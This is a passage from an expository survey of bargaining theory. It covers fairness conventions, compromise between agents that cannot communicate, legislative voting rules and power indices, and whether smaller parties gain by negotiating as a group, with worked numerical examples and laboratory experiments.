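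O'Connor and Justin Bruner then gave one group more power in three versions of the model. In the first, its members did better when bargaining broke down. In the second, they had more income from elsewhere, so each bargain mattered less to them. In the third, they had a better option if they chose not to bargain, as when an established academic can publish alone more easily than a graduate student can. Each advantage made the population more likely to reach a convention that favoured the stronger group. O'Connor adds that the advantages can build up, because a group that gets more from bargaining has more to fall back on in later bargains.

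In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell reaches a more hopeful result about people's preferences. Some players in the model care only about what they get. Others dislike inequality, so they subtract a fraction of the gap between the two shares from the value of their own. Players repeatedly face the same partner, ask for a low, medium or high share, and learn from how that partner has behaved. Types that earn more material goods become more common in later generations. Players who dislike inequality eventually take over the population, provided there are some at the start.

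This result requires learning. Torsell contrasts it with a model by Kim and Lee, in which dislike of inequality spread when players knew their partner's type but did not spread reliably when they were unsure of it.

The two models are compatible. Torsell's players have no group labels, and both get nothing if they fail to agree, so neither has more power. A dislike of inequality also doesn't guarantee equal shares. In one of Torsell's examples, two players divide 10, and each values an outcome at their own share minus a quarter of the gap between the shares. A player who gets 2.5 while the other gets 7.5 values this outcome at 1.25, which is still better than nothing, so the unequal split is stable even though both players dislike it. The player with less would prefer a breakdown only if the players subtracted more than half of the gap.

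### An experiment on unequal power

If an unequal balance of power can be good for total output and still be unfair, lawmakers have to choose between output and fairness. Nicholas and Rai, in *Are Efficient Bargaining Power Disparities Unfair?*, tested whether this conflict appears in the laboratory. In their experiment, a proposer offers part of a sum of money to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; if not, the responder gets nothing and the proposer still gets a fixed amount, x. The higher x is, the less a refusal hurts the proposer. The proposers stated an offer for each of several values of x, and the responders stated the smallest offer they would accept.

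Nicholas and Rai treated money that a proposer got after a refusal as less valuable than money the pair shared by agreement. Suppose the sum is 100, the proposer gets 60 after a refusal, and responders accept 70% of offers. On average, agreements produce 70 and refusals produce 18. Nicholas and Rai counted a level of power as inefficient if another level produced more from agreements, no more from refusals, and at least as large a total. They also counted a level as inefficient if it produced more from refusals than from agreements, and another level produced less from refusals and at least as much from agreements, even if the total was lower.

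They called a level of power unfair if the average offer was below the average minimum that responders would accept and selfish proposers also offered less on average than other proposers. The other proposers' offers served as a guide to what a reasonable person would do.

Low disparity was fair and efficient, while high disparity was unfair and inefficient. The pattern was similar in a second treatment, where people could choose between an outside payment and bargaining over a larger sum as the weaker party. Nicholas and Rai found no robust evidence that any efficient disparity was unfair.

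This result depends a good deal on the definitions. If x equals the whole sum, no money is lost, so this extreme disparity would be perfectly efficient by the usual measure of total output. It looks inefficient only because Nicholas and Rai discount money taken without consent. There are good reasons for the discount, but it builds part of what people mean by fairness into the measure of efficiency.

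Their fairness tests could also miss the kind of unfairness in O'Connor's models. If everyone expects members of one group to accept 40, proposers will offer 40 whether or not they are selfish, and responders will accept, so the convention would pass both tests.

### Compromise without communication

Agents who have no contact can't complain about an offer or refuse it, so they need some other way to reach fair terms. In evidential cooperation in large worlds, each agent reasons that similar agents far away will probably make similar choices. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* explains the idea with a game for 20 people. Each can take $5 or give $2 to each of the others. Whatever the others do, each person is better off taking the money, but if they all think alike, they will all get $5 or all get $38. A person who gives therefore has evidence that the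 others are giving too.

Knowing what to do is much harder when the agents' situations differ. In Oesterheld's example, three people have different amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake and different tastes. They can send each other cake but can't talk. Many exchanges would make all three better off, but none is the obvious choice.

Oesterheld proposes that all the agents maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that don't favour whoever is choosing. If each agent gave its own values extra weight, it would sometimes take a benefit for itself when it could have given another agent a slightly larger one, and all of them would miss out on gains.

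The agents still have to choose the weights. A simple method is to put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and add them up. Oesterheld rejects this because some agents could lose by taking part. The method favors parties with little power, so a millionaire who compromised with a beggar would spend half of her resources on the beggar's wishes and get very little back. An agent who cares mainly about something that is rarely possible would also do badly, because most decisions would barely change its score and would nearly always go the other agent's way.

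Instead, he proposes weights that give every agent the same expected gain from the compromise. This still requires comparing gains between agents, but mistakes in the comparison do less damage because everyone gains something. He also suggests that gains should perhaps be proportional to the resources behind each set of values, because agents with common values might otherwise have little reason to join. He leaves the exact rule open.

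Fairness also depends on when the agents fix the weights. In another of Oesterheld's examples, one agent values strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite preference. Tomorrow each will control a machine that makes only one flavour, the same for both, but they don't yet know which. Each will be able to send itself one portion or send the other agent 1.2 portions. If they agree today on equal weights, the agent who prefers that flavour will get 2.2 portions and the other will get none. If both flavours are equally likely, each can expect 2.2 units of utility, compared with 1.5 if they both act selfishly. Oesterheld thinks they should commit before they find out the flavour, so for him a compromise can be fair even if it leaves somebody worse off in the end.

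Treutlein agrees that agents whose utilities simply add up across distant places must all maximise the same weighted sum to avoid waste. He objects to choosing the weights by first putting the utilities on a common scale. One popular method scales them so that each agent's utilities vary equally across the possible outcomes. In Treutlein's counterexample, two players get 0 each if they act selfishly, but the method selects an outcome where the first gets −1 and the second gets 3. None of the four possible outcomes gives the first player more than 0, so no deal could have benefited both players. One example can't show how often the method leaves a player worse off, and Treutlein leaves open when such methods are safe.

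Treutlein's alternative is to choose the agreement first and then work out which weights would lead to it. He suggests the Nash solution, mainly as a focal point, meaning an answer that agents can expect each other to find without talking. It is simple, and theorists have also derived it by replacing Nash's independence condition with the requirement that the result shouldn't change if we fix some parties' payoffs and let the rest renegotiate. Treutlein also observes that searches turn up more than ten times as many papers connecting models of negotiation with Nash's solution as with Kalai and Smorodinsky's. He admits that this may be partly because Nash is famous and his solution came first. The difference in paper counts is weak evidence about what agents in a completely different civilisation would find obvious.

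### Rare values and little power

Values can be rare because they are hard to satisfy or because few agents hold them. Oesterheld's equal gains protect values that are hard to satisfy. He suggests that agents should perhaps give these values extra attention whenever there is a chance to satisfy them, since their holders would otherwise have little reason to cooperate.

Values that few agents hold get a smaller share under the Nash bargaining solution. In one of Treutlein's examples, two of three players share a goal, the third has a different one, and they divide a surplus of 1 between the two goals. The Nash solution gives two thirds to the shared goal and one third to the other, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives half to each. Treutlein prefers the Nash result because it counts the two players who agree as two parties, but the third player would prefer the equal split.

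He applies the same principle when agents don't know who else exists. In another example, three quarters of agents are one type and a quarter are another. If each type pursues only its own values, they get 0.75 and 0.25. Treutlein weights each type by how common it is, and the Nash solution then gives them about 0.92 and 0.39. With equal weights, the rarer type would get about 0.48. The weights are unequal because dividing one type into two identical halves shouldn't increase its influence. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) similarly weight each moral theory by how likely an undecided person thinks it is to be true.

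They also point out that when the bargaining is only a metaphor, there may be no fact about what would happen without an agreement. The fallback could be the worst result for every theory, or a lottery in which each theory has a chance of deciding everything. Somebody has to choose the fallback, which can change the result. The same problem arises with distant agents, although Treutlein thinks it plausible to start from what each would do if it pursued only its own values.

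Agents with unusual values also lose if others doubt that they exist. In a model where extra resources bring diminishing returns, Treutlein finds that two types of agents gain about 41% from compromise if each thinks the other makes up half of all agents. If each thinks the other makes up only a quarter, the gain falls to about 5%. The drop is less steep when returns diminish faster.

What agents with little power gain depends largely on whether they have to give something in return. Oesterheld argues that we should help agents who can't help us, because our decision to do so is evidence that others will help us even though we can't help them. Treutlein thinks it would be unfair for a party to contribute very little and gain a lot. An agent that can help somebody, even if not the agents who help it, could meet both standards. An agent that can't help anyone would benefit from Oesterheld's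 argument, but would get nothing under his suggestion that gains should be proportional to resources.

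## When can a smaller participant be outvoted or left out?

C would get something under every standard applied to its share, but in practice it may get nothing if A and B don't need its consent. Whether they need it depends on the decision rule, which determines how many parties a proposer has to win over.

### How many votes a proposer has to buy

The standard model, from *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989), extends Rubinstein's model of alternating offers to groups that vote. In each round, a randomly chosen member proposes how to divide a pie, and everyone votes. If enough members vote yes, each member gets the proposed share and the game ends. If not, the pie shrinks to δ times its size and another randomly chosen member makes a proposal.

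Suppose there are three members, the pie is worth 1 and δ is 0.9. If the first proposal fails, the pie will be worth 0.9, and each member can expect a third of that, or 0.3, on average. A member will therefore vote for any proposal that gives it at least 0.3. Under majority rule the proposer needs only one vote besides its own, so it offers 0.3 to one member, keeps 0.7 and gives the third member nothing. Under unanimity it has to give 0.3 to each of the other two and keeps 0.4. The first proposal passes in both cases.

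The proposer must offer 0.3 for each vote under either rule, and the rules differ only in how many other members' votes it needs. With nine members and the same δ, it must offer 0.1 for each vote.

| Votes needed out of nine | Proposer keeps | Members who get 0.1 | Members who get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 8 | 0 |

Before the draw, each of the three members is equally likely to end up with 0.7, 0.3 or nothing under majority rule, and its average share is a third under either rule. If A, B and C divided their surplus of 40 in this way and kept their fallbacks, C would gain 13.3 on average under either rule, the same as under the Nash solution. But under majority rule it would have a one in three chance of gaining nothing. That risk matters more to a small institute whose survival depends on a single agreement than to a large developer that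 signs dozens and can expect its results to average out. The members' equal prospects also depend on the random draw. If A always made the proposals and always chose B as its partner, C would never gain anything.

The model's prediction holds only if members ignore earlier rounds. If members remember those rounds, according to the study notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2016), any division can be stable with five members and a δ above 0.875. Members reject any proposal that departs from the division, and the next proposer gives whoever made it a share of zero. This could sustain a custom of equal shares, but also one of always excluding the same member.

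Amendments also help members whom a proposer would like to exclude. If another random draw decides who may amend the proposal, an excluded member may be drawn and replace it. The proposer therefore has a reason to offer a share to more members than it needs, although agreement may take longer.

### The cheapest partner

Under majority rule, a proposer looks for the partner who will accept the smallest share, so a weak position can make a member more likely to be included. Suppose three members have at most two rounds to divide a total of 1, and their chances of being the proposer in each round are 40%, 30% and 30%. The proposer in the last round can take everything, because the others get nothing if they refuse. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, a first-round proposer must offer 0.36 for the first member's vote but only 0.27 for either of the others' votes. The other two members therefore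 leave the first member out when they propose. The first member gets 0.73 if it proposes in the first round and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.29, while the other two average 0.35 each.

A poor fallback can help in the same way. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018) in which proposers were more likely to exclude the player with the better fallback. But proposers include the party with the poor fallback because it will accept so little.

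It can be hard to tell which partner is weaker. In a version of the 2025 paper's main example, Alice, Bob and Carol divide 100 by majority rule. Alice proposes first, then Bob, then Carol, and none of them minds waiting. If all three proposals fail, Alice gets 20, Bob gets 30 and Carol gets 50. Carol seems strongest because she has the best fallback and makes the last proposal.

Working backwards gives the opposite answer. In the third round, Carol would offer Alice 20 for her vote and keep 80. In the second round, Bob can therefore get Alice's vote for 20, keep 80 and give Carol nothing. Carol gains nothing by rejecting Alice's first proposal, so Alice can keep the whole 100 with Carol's vote. If Carol needed a reason to vote yes, a penny would be enough. Bob would exclude Carol in the second round because she would be so strong in the third. Apart from one borderline case, she is Alice's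 weaker partner whatever the three fallbacks are.

Agranov, Ali and their colleagues tested this reasoning with students at the University of California, Irvine, and at Caltech. In the two-round games, the two proposers had fallbacks of 5% of the prize each and the third player had a fallback of 90%. The third player was still the weaker partner, because the second proposer could exclude it by offering the first proposer 5% for their vote. When students made an offer to just one partner, those at Irvine chose the wrong one almost two thirds of the time, compared with 12% of the time at Caltech.

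The students agreed to equal splits more often in the longer games. At Irvine, equal splits made up 13% of the accepted first proposals in one-round games and 81% in three-round games. At Caltech they rose from 22% to 52%. About half of the equal splits in the three-round games at Irvine, and most of those at Caltech, were equal only between two players and gave the third nothing.

Students were more likely to reject unequal offers in the three-round games, but in the one-round games inequality had no detectable effect on their votes once their own share was taken into account. Given how students voted, even a completely selfish proposer at Irvine would have done best by keeping only about 51%. Weak partners did better because it was hard to tell who was weak. An AI agent that can easily work backwards through many rounds might remove this protection, although the experiment tested only people.

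The theory also predicts that a proposer does better when everyone knows who will propose next. In three-round games with fallbacks of zero, the first proposer should get two thirds if the order is unpredictable and everything if the players learn one round ahead who the next proposer is. At Irvine, first proposers got between 41% and 44% regardless of what the players knew about the order.

### Votes and voting power

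A party's number of votes is a poor guide to whether others need its support. In the parliament with 49, 48 and 3 seats, the smallest party was as useful a partner as the other two. But in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, Luxembourg's vote could never change the result between 1958 and 1972. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes, so Luxembourg's vote would have mattered only if the other countries' yes votes added up to exactly 11. That was impossible because those countries all had even numbers of votes.

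The **Banzhaf index** measures this kind of power. For each voter, we count the ways the others could vote that would make its own vote decisive, then divide by the sum of these counts for all voters. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) applies the index to the 1958 Council, where, for any one country, the other five could vote in 32 different ways.

| Country | Votes | Share of the votes | Decisive, out of 32 | Banzhaf index |
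|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany and Italy, each | 4 | 23.5% | 10 | 23.8% |
| Belgium and the Netherlands, each | 2 | 11.8% | 6 | 14.3% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0% |

The index compares voters under a single rule. It can mislead us about changes over time, because a voter's index may rise if the other voters lose more power than it does. For comparisons between rules, Felsenthal and Machover use the undivided fraction, which is 10/32 for France. By this measure, Luxembourg gained power when new members joined in 1973, 1981 and 1995, although we might expect its share of the votes to matter less in a bigger Council. Felsenthal and Machover attribute these gains mostly to blunders in allocating the votes.

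The textbook story about Luxembourg is correct about the arithmetic but leaves out much of the history. As *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) explains, the simple 12-vote rule applied when the treaty required the Council to act on a proposal from the European Commission. Other decisions by weighted vote also needed the support of four of the six countries. Germany, France and Italy had 12 votes together, but for these decisions they needed a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg. Amending a Commission proposal required unanimity.

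Every country also had a veto until the end of 1965. In 1966, after France boycotted the Council, the members agreed to keep negotiating whenever a decision threatened a country's vital interests, which gave each of them an informal veto. Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, proposed that compromise while chairing the Council. Luxembourg was therefore powerless under only one voting rule, and for much of the period it had other ways to protect itself.

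The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely and ignores who makes the proposals. In a Baron–Ferejohn game with the Council's weights, Luxembourg could expect to gain something as long as it had a chance of being the proposer. The others would have to consider its proposal and might accept it to avoid a delay.

### What a veto costs

A veto protects a smaller participant much better than a few votes do. In the three-member game, it guarantees each member at least 0.3. The usual argument against it comes from James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They argued that people choosing a decision rule should consider both how others' decisions might harm them and the time and effort needed to reach decisions. Requiring more votes reduces the harm but also encourages members to hold out for a bigger share.

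Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, tested this argument with 48 students in Oxford. Groups of three divided £20, which shrank by 10% after each failed round. Under majority rule, 87% of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70% under unanimity.

Under majority rule, about half of the proposals in the first period were three-way equal splits, but in the last ten periods more than three quarters gave one member nothing. The partner who was included was offered 42% on average, more than the 30% the theory predicts. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave all three members at least 30%.

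Unanimity lowered the pass rate partly because it needs one more yes vote, but individual students were also more likely to vote no. When offered the minimum they should accept in theory, they rejected it 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% of the time under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg suggest that people are more careful about voting no under majority rule because the next proposal might exclude them. The rule made no difference to how often students rejected more generous offers.

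Delay cost little in this experiment. In the first round, 30% of proposals failed instead of 13%, and each failure cost £2, so the extra loss was about 34p per group. That seems a small loss for preventing one member from going home with nothing. But holding out hardly benefited the students who did it. In the 22 cases Miller and Vanberg could follow, students rejected offers that averaged 28%, and the next offers to them averaged 32%. If those are percentages of the remaining money, they gained about 16p while the group lost £2. Delay would do far more harm if the members were trying to agree on how to respond to a dangerous AI system.

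In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014), the same two economists found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules. Unanimity caused extra delay in small and large groups, but contrary to the economists' expectations, the extra delay was no greater in large groups. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, groups that needed unanimity talked for longer, even though every second of discussion increased the risk that the talks would break down.

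A veto can also block a project that would greatly benefit most members and slightly harm one. In principle, the others can compensate that member and still be better off, provided money can make up for the harm.

The veto also has to belong to the party that needs protection. Miller and Vanberg describe an experiment by Kagel and colleagues (2010) in which only one of three players had a veto. That player got a larger share, and agreements took longer. If A had a veto and C didn't, C would share the harm from the delay without getting any protection.

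Unanimity can sometimes produce a better result for the whole group. Suppose three members can divide 100 today or 120 tomorrow, which is their last chance. Each is equally likely to be tomorrow's proposer, who will take everything, so each can expect 40 on average by waiting. Under majority rule, today's proposer can win a second vote by giving one member 40 and keep 60, so the group settles for 100. Under unanimity, the proposer would have to give each of the others 40 and keep only 20, so it prefers to wait, and the group gets 120. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2022) reports laboratory support for the prediction that majorities can agree too early in this way, though shares under majority rule were more equal than the theory predicts.

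A rule that requires more than a simple majority but less than unanimity offers some of the same protection, and it can also help a group bargain with an outsider. The University of Utah's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining* describes Ravideep Sethi and WonSeok Yoo's model of countries that have to ratify a treaty. If a simple majority of US senators could approve a treaty with Canada, Canada could offer terms that benefited only 26 of the 50 states. If approval takes two thirds, the terms have to appeal to 34 states, which makes it harder for Canada to play the states off against each other.

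Sethi and Yoo also found that delegating the talks to a few members weakens the group. Members left out of the talks know they can't shape a better deal later, so they accept a worse one now. Their example is the 1944 water treaty between the United States and Mexico. The United States gained a larger share of the Rio Grande, which only Texas could use, and gave Mexico more water from the Colorado River, which mostly supplied farmers in California. The Senate had delegated important parts of the negotiation to a committee whose chairman came from Texas. The treaty still needed the votes of 64 of the 96 senators, which limited how far Mexico could favour Texas at California's expense.

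## Do smaller participants gain by negotiating as a group?

B and C might try to improve their position by negotiating with A as one party, as trade unions and blocs of small states do in the belief that unity brings strength. In bargaining theory, the result depends mainly on whether the members can replace one another. If A needs only one of them, negotiating together stops A from playing them off against each other. If A needs both, each already has a veto, and negotiating together can leave them with less than they would get separately.

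### How a group can lose a veto

Suppose the programme can't go ahead unless A, B and C all agree. If they negotiate separately, the Nash solution gives each of them a third of the surplus of 40, so B gets 33.3 and C gets 13.3. If B and C appoint a single negotiator, there are only two parties, and each gains half the surplus. A then gets 60. B and C split the other 20 equally, so B gets 30 and C gets 10.

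This is the **joint-bargaining paradox**, which John Harsanyi pointed out in 1977. B and C lose by joining because A then faces one veto instead of two. The loss can be much larger in a bigger negotiation. If ten equal parties must all agree, four of them get a total of 40% of the surplus by negotiating separately but only a seventh, about 14%, by negotiating as one. The share of each of the six outsiders rises from 10% to 14%.

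Chae and Heidhues (2001), in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, treat a group as an institutional player whose preferences combine those of its members. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, set out the formula. It is a weighted Nash solution in which each member's weight is one divided by the size of its group. If B and C form a group, the agreement maximises

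(uA − 40) × (uB − 20)^½ × (uC − 0)^½.

The weights in a group always add up to one, so a group of fifty has the same total weight as a single party negotiating alone. One condition behind the formula is that if all the members of a group are alike, one of them can negotiate for the rest without changing what anyone gets. This means that extra members add nothing to the group's bargaining power. Bergantiños and colleagues also showed that five other ways of extending the theory to groups lead to the same formula when every party has a veto.

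B and C could avoid the loss by agreeing to share their winnings while still negotiating separately. Imai argues that the paradox depends on the group having to act as a single party. In a model by Imai and Watanabe, members signed a binding contract to share their money but still accepted or rejected offers individually. Forming a group in this way made no difference to what anyone received.

A sharing contract can even make a group stronger. In Imai's three-party example, the two risk-averse parties get half the money between them if they negotiate separately, but only a third if one representative negotiates for both. They get two thirds if they sign a contract that makes one member's payment rise with the square of the pair's total. That member's utility is the square root of its payment, so under the contract its utility rises in proportion to the pair's total, and it bargains as firmly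 as a risk-neutral party would.

The benefit may go mostly to whoever proposes the contract. In the equilibrium Imai derives, a risk-averse proposer gets 7/15 of the money and its risk-averse partner gets 1/5, less than the 1/4 the partner would get if nobody could form a group.

### When one member can replace another

Now suppose A needs only one of B and C to produce 100, and B and C can't produce anything without A. The core gives everything to A. If B were getting 5, A could switch to C and offer it 1, and B would have to ask for even less to win A back. The Shapley value gives B and C 16.7 each. B adds 100 only if it joins after A and before C, which happens in one of the six possible orders, and the same goes for C. If B and C negotiate as one party, A can't produce anything without them. An equal split with A then gives them 50, or 25 each.

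A hundred warehouse workers who can all do the same job have a lot to gain by negotiating together, which is the usual case for a trade union. An airline's pilots and mechanics have less to gain from joining forces, because either group can ground the planes on its own. Horn and Wolinsky modelled the choice between joint and separate negotiation in 1988 for a firm that employs two types of workers.

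Many groups fall somewhere in between. For three parties there is a simple test, if we use the Shapley value both before and after two of them join forces. We add up the surpluses that the three possible pairs could each produce on their own, and compare the total with the surplus from a full agreement. If the pairs' total is higher, any two parties that join forces together gain a sixth of the difference at the third's expense, and if it is lower, they together lose a sixth of the difference to the third.

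| Situation | Surpluses of the three pairs, added up | Surplus of all three | Change for B and C together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every party has a veto | 0 | 40 | −6.7 |
| Original example, where pairs may go ahead | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| A needs only one of B and C | 200 | 100 | +16.7 |

In the original example, B and C neither gain nor lose by negotiating as a group. The gain from joining forces is the same whichever two parties do it, so when A needs only one of B and C, B gains as much by joining A as by joining C. If B joins A, C gets nothing.

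### Keeping the right to make proposals

Chae and Heidhues explain the Harsanyi paradox by saying that the members of a group exchange several "rights to talk" for one. In *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, Vidal-Puga (2005) interprets a right to talk as the right to make proposals, and asks what would happen if members kept theirs.

In his model, each group randomly chooses a member to draft a proposal, which the rest of the group must accept. One group's proposal then goes to the outsiders. A group's chance of having its proposal chosen is proportional to its size, rather than equal for every group as in an earlier version, so B and C together keep the two chances in three that they had separately. If an outsider rejects the proposal, either the talks start again or the whole proposing group drops out.

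When all three must agree, B and C together now have twice A's weight, so they get two thirds of the surplus of 40. B ends up with 33.3 and C with 13.3, the same as if they had negotiated separately. If pairs may go ahead alone, B and C each gain 2.5 by negotiating as a group. B gets 37.5 under Vidal-Puga's rule, up from 35 under the Shapley value, and C gets 12.5, up from 10.

The published version, *The Harsanyi paradox and the “right to talk” in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2012), shows that the paradox disappears in convex games. In these games, a party adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it. The example with the three organisations is convex because each organisation adds more to the other two together than to either one alone.

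Keeping the right to make proposals can also help members who can't fully trust each other. Vidal-Puga discusses an example by Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis in which two parties bargain with a third. When everyone has full information, joining forces raises each partner's payoff from 1.22 to 1.25. When they have private information, the partners can achieve less together, and joining forces lowers each partner's payoff from about 1.14 to 1.13. If they join forces but each keeps the right to make proposals, each gets 1.17.

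The trouble with this rule is that a party can gain by adding members who contribute nothing. Suppose two parties would split 1 equally, but one brings a companion who contributes nothing. Under Vidal-Puga's rule, that party gets 7/12, the companion gets 1/12, and the other party's share falls from a half to a third. Vidal-Puga defends the result with an example from Hart and Kurz, in which a person who has to check with a spouse may get a better deal because the other side must convince them both. That is plausible for a couple, but an organisation that negotiates through software could add members very easily. Anyone who adopted the rule would need to decide who counts as a separate party.

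### When A and B form the group

A and B can also threaten to go ahead together without C. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, propose a solution in which this threat changes the outcome only if A and B could do better without C than under the division that would otherwise be chosen. As in Nash's theory, the parties subtract their individual fallbacks before dividing the surplus. They use what a coalition could get only to rule out divisions that the coalition could improve on. Of the remaining divisions, the solution selects the one with the largest product of gains.

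With the original figures, equal gains give A and B a combined 86.7 and C 13.3. A and B could get only 80 by leaving, so their alternative doesn't affect the split. If they could get 95 without C, they would refuse 86.7, and C's share would fall to 5, with 57.5 for A and 37.5 for B. This is much like the outside option principle, but applied to a group. A and B gain nothing from improving their alternative until it is worth 86.7, and each unit beyond that comes out of C's share.

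Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution*, arrived at the same kind of solution from a model of the negotiations. In each period, a randomly chosen party makes a proposal, and the full group or a smaller team may form. If the parties are patient enough and an efficient equilibrium with unchanging strategies exists, its payoffs must be close to this solution.

Vohra and Ray start from axioms instead. Most are Nash's conditions adapted to groups, but one is new. Suppose only two agreements are available and the solution selects both. The new axiom requires that we can increase every party's payoff, by the same factors in both agreements, so that the solution still selects the first one. Together with the others, this axiom rules out formulas that subtract part of what a coalition could earn. It is less obvious than Nash's conditions, and Vohra and Ray leave readers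 to judge whether it is satisfactory.

The result also depends on how freely A and B can divide the 95. Vohra and Ray then assume that every coalition uses the same solution internally, so A would have to get 57.5 and B 37.5. The pair will leave only if both of them gain, so giving one of them that much is enough to keep them from leaving. If A gets 57.5, B and C can share the rest equally after B receives its fallback of 20. C then gets 11.25 instead of 5.

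The same assumption helps B and C when A needs only one of them. A can expect 50 from a deal with either, because neither may undercut the other by accepting less than half. The solution therefore gives A 50 and B and C 25 each, as if B and C had negotiated as one party. If B and C could enforce a custom against undercutting, they might not need a joint negotiator.

### When staying outside pays

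Joining a group is less attractive when outsiders benefit from its work. Vohra and Ray give the example of three identical countries that each pay to reduce pollution, which benefits all three equally. If all three cooperate, each gets 3.46. If one leaves, it gets 3.50 and the other two get 2.89 each. Those two reduce pollution less than before, but they still gain by cooperating with each other, since each country would get 2.67 with no cooperation at all. Every country would prefer to be the outsider, so the full agreement fails even though it produces the largest total.

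A group can be more stable when one member's departure would cause the rest to split up. In Vohra and Ray's example, three identical firms earn 9 each when they compete and 12 each when all three form a cartel. A firm that left the cartel would earn 16 if the other two stayed together. But those two would earn only 16 between them, compared with 18 if they competed, so they would split up as well. The firm that left would soon earn only 9, so it stays in the cartel.

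In a research race where two firms that work together can easily beat a third, the main threat to the full group comes from pairs. Vohra and Ray found that the full group can survive, but only by giving unequal shares to identical firms. To tell whether a group will hold together, smaller participants may therefore need to know what the remaining members would do after others leave.

### Tying separate deals together

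Smaller participants often make separate deals with the same outsider and have no joint project that needs them all. Konrad and Cusack (2013), in *Hanging Together or Being Hung Separately*, study two governments that each want something from an outside party, such as a tax haven that could share information about bank accounts. Each government's deal is worth between 0 and 1 to it, and only that government knows the value. The outside party names its prices, and the governments can only accept or refuse.

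The governments may decide separately or form a group. In a loose group, neither deal happens unless both governments accept. In a tight group, they tell each other what the deals are worth, accept if the total value exceeds the total price, and compensate each other. If the two values are independent, Konrad and Cusack's formulas give these averages.

| | Separate governments | Loose group | Tight group |
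|---|---|---|---|
| Price per deal | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Chance that each deal happens | 50% | 44% | 67% |
| Gain per government | 0.125 | 0.148 | 0.137 |
| Outside party's gain | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Total gain | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

The loose group gets a lower price because the outside party now loses both deals if either government refuses. Tying the deals together gives each government a veto over both, whereas B and C lost a veto by joining forces. The arrangement is wasteful because one government can block a deal that would have suited the other. The tight group avoids much of this waste, and even the outside party does better than when it deals with the governments separately.

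Neither type of group is always the better choice. If the two governments always value their deals equally, both types lose their advantage. If a high value for one government always means an equally low value for the other, the outside party can predict the tight group's total value exactly and charge all of it. A tight group also needs its members to share information honestly and pay each other. Konrad and Cusack assume that members can do this. They note that explicit side payments are rare in the European Union, although budget negotiations offer ways to compensate members.

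Negotiating as a group may help even when each member faces a different outsider. In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, Chae and Heidhues consider two cable television operators in separate towns, each negotiating with a different broadcaster. If the operators merge, they enter each negotiation expecting income from the other negotiation, and they share the loss if one breaks down. Both effects can make them less afraid of a breakdown, and so get them better terms. When the operators can sign a binding contract with each other, the proof assumes that they are risk-averse, which is reasonable for a small organisation that depends on a few deals.

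### An experiment on collective bargaining

Berninghaus, Güth and Keser (1999), in *Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment*, tested whether people bargain as a group when, in theory, they should. They assigned 144 students in Karlsruhe to the roles of X, Y and Z for 20 rounds. X and Y could each bargain separately with Z over 97 units of experimental money, or bargain as a group with Z over 194 units and split their share equally. They bargained as a group only if both voted for it.

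X's fallback was 0 and Y's was 24, but their joint fallback was 36. Z's was 11 in each separate negotiation and 22 in the joint one. The two sides in each negotiation played Nash's demand game, except that each also named a minimum. If their demands were incompatible but their minimums were compatible, each got its minimum.

| Predicted payoff | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bargaining | 43 | 55 | 96 |
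| Collective bargaining | 52 | 52 | 90 |

Y should have voted against collective bargaining, because an equal split would leave it 3 worse off, even though the pair would gain 6 in total. But Y players voted for it 51% of the time and X players 77% of the time, and 40% of all bargaining was collective. Collective bargaining did not decline significantly as players gained experience between the first ten rounds and the last ten.

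Collective bargaining did not significantly change what X and Y earned, but it reduced what Z earned. Z players would settle for less per opponent against the pair than against either player alone, so they seem to have thought the pair was stronger. *Unity suggests strength* (2003), the published version of the study, attributes Z's loss to more frequent breakdowns in negotiation, caused by the pair's greater ambition.

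The experiment doesn't test the joint-bargaining paradox, because X and Y could each make a deal with Z without the other. The design also gave the pair a better joint fallback than its members had separately, which should have helped the pair. Berninghaus, Güth and Lechler (2002), in *Decentralized versus collective bargaining*, ran a related experiment with only two possible contracts, in which collective bargaining could raise, lower or leave unchanged the two partners' combined payoff. Participants responded to the strategic situation, but not in the way the Nash solution predicted.

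## Can a weaker party hold out for a fair deal?

A smaller participant that negotiates alone can still turn down an offer it considers unfair. If it accepts anything better than its fallback, a partner who knows this has no reason to offer more. But if it refuses everything below its own idea of a fair share, it will lose deals with partners who sincerely disagree about what is fair. Most of the policies theorists have explored between these extremes require the weaker party to give up some of its own gains so that its partner doesn't benefit from making unfair offers.

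### Refusing some of the time

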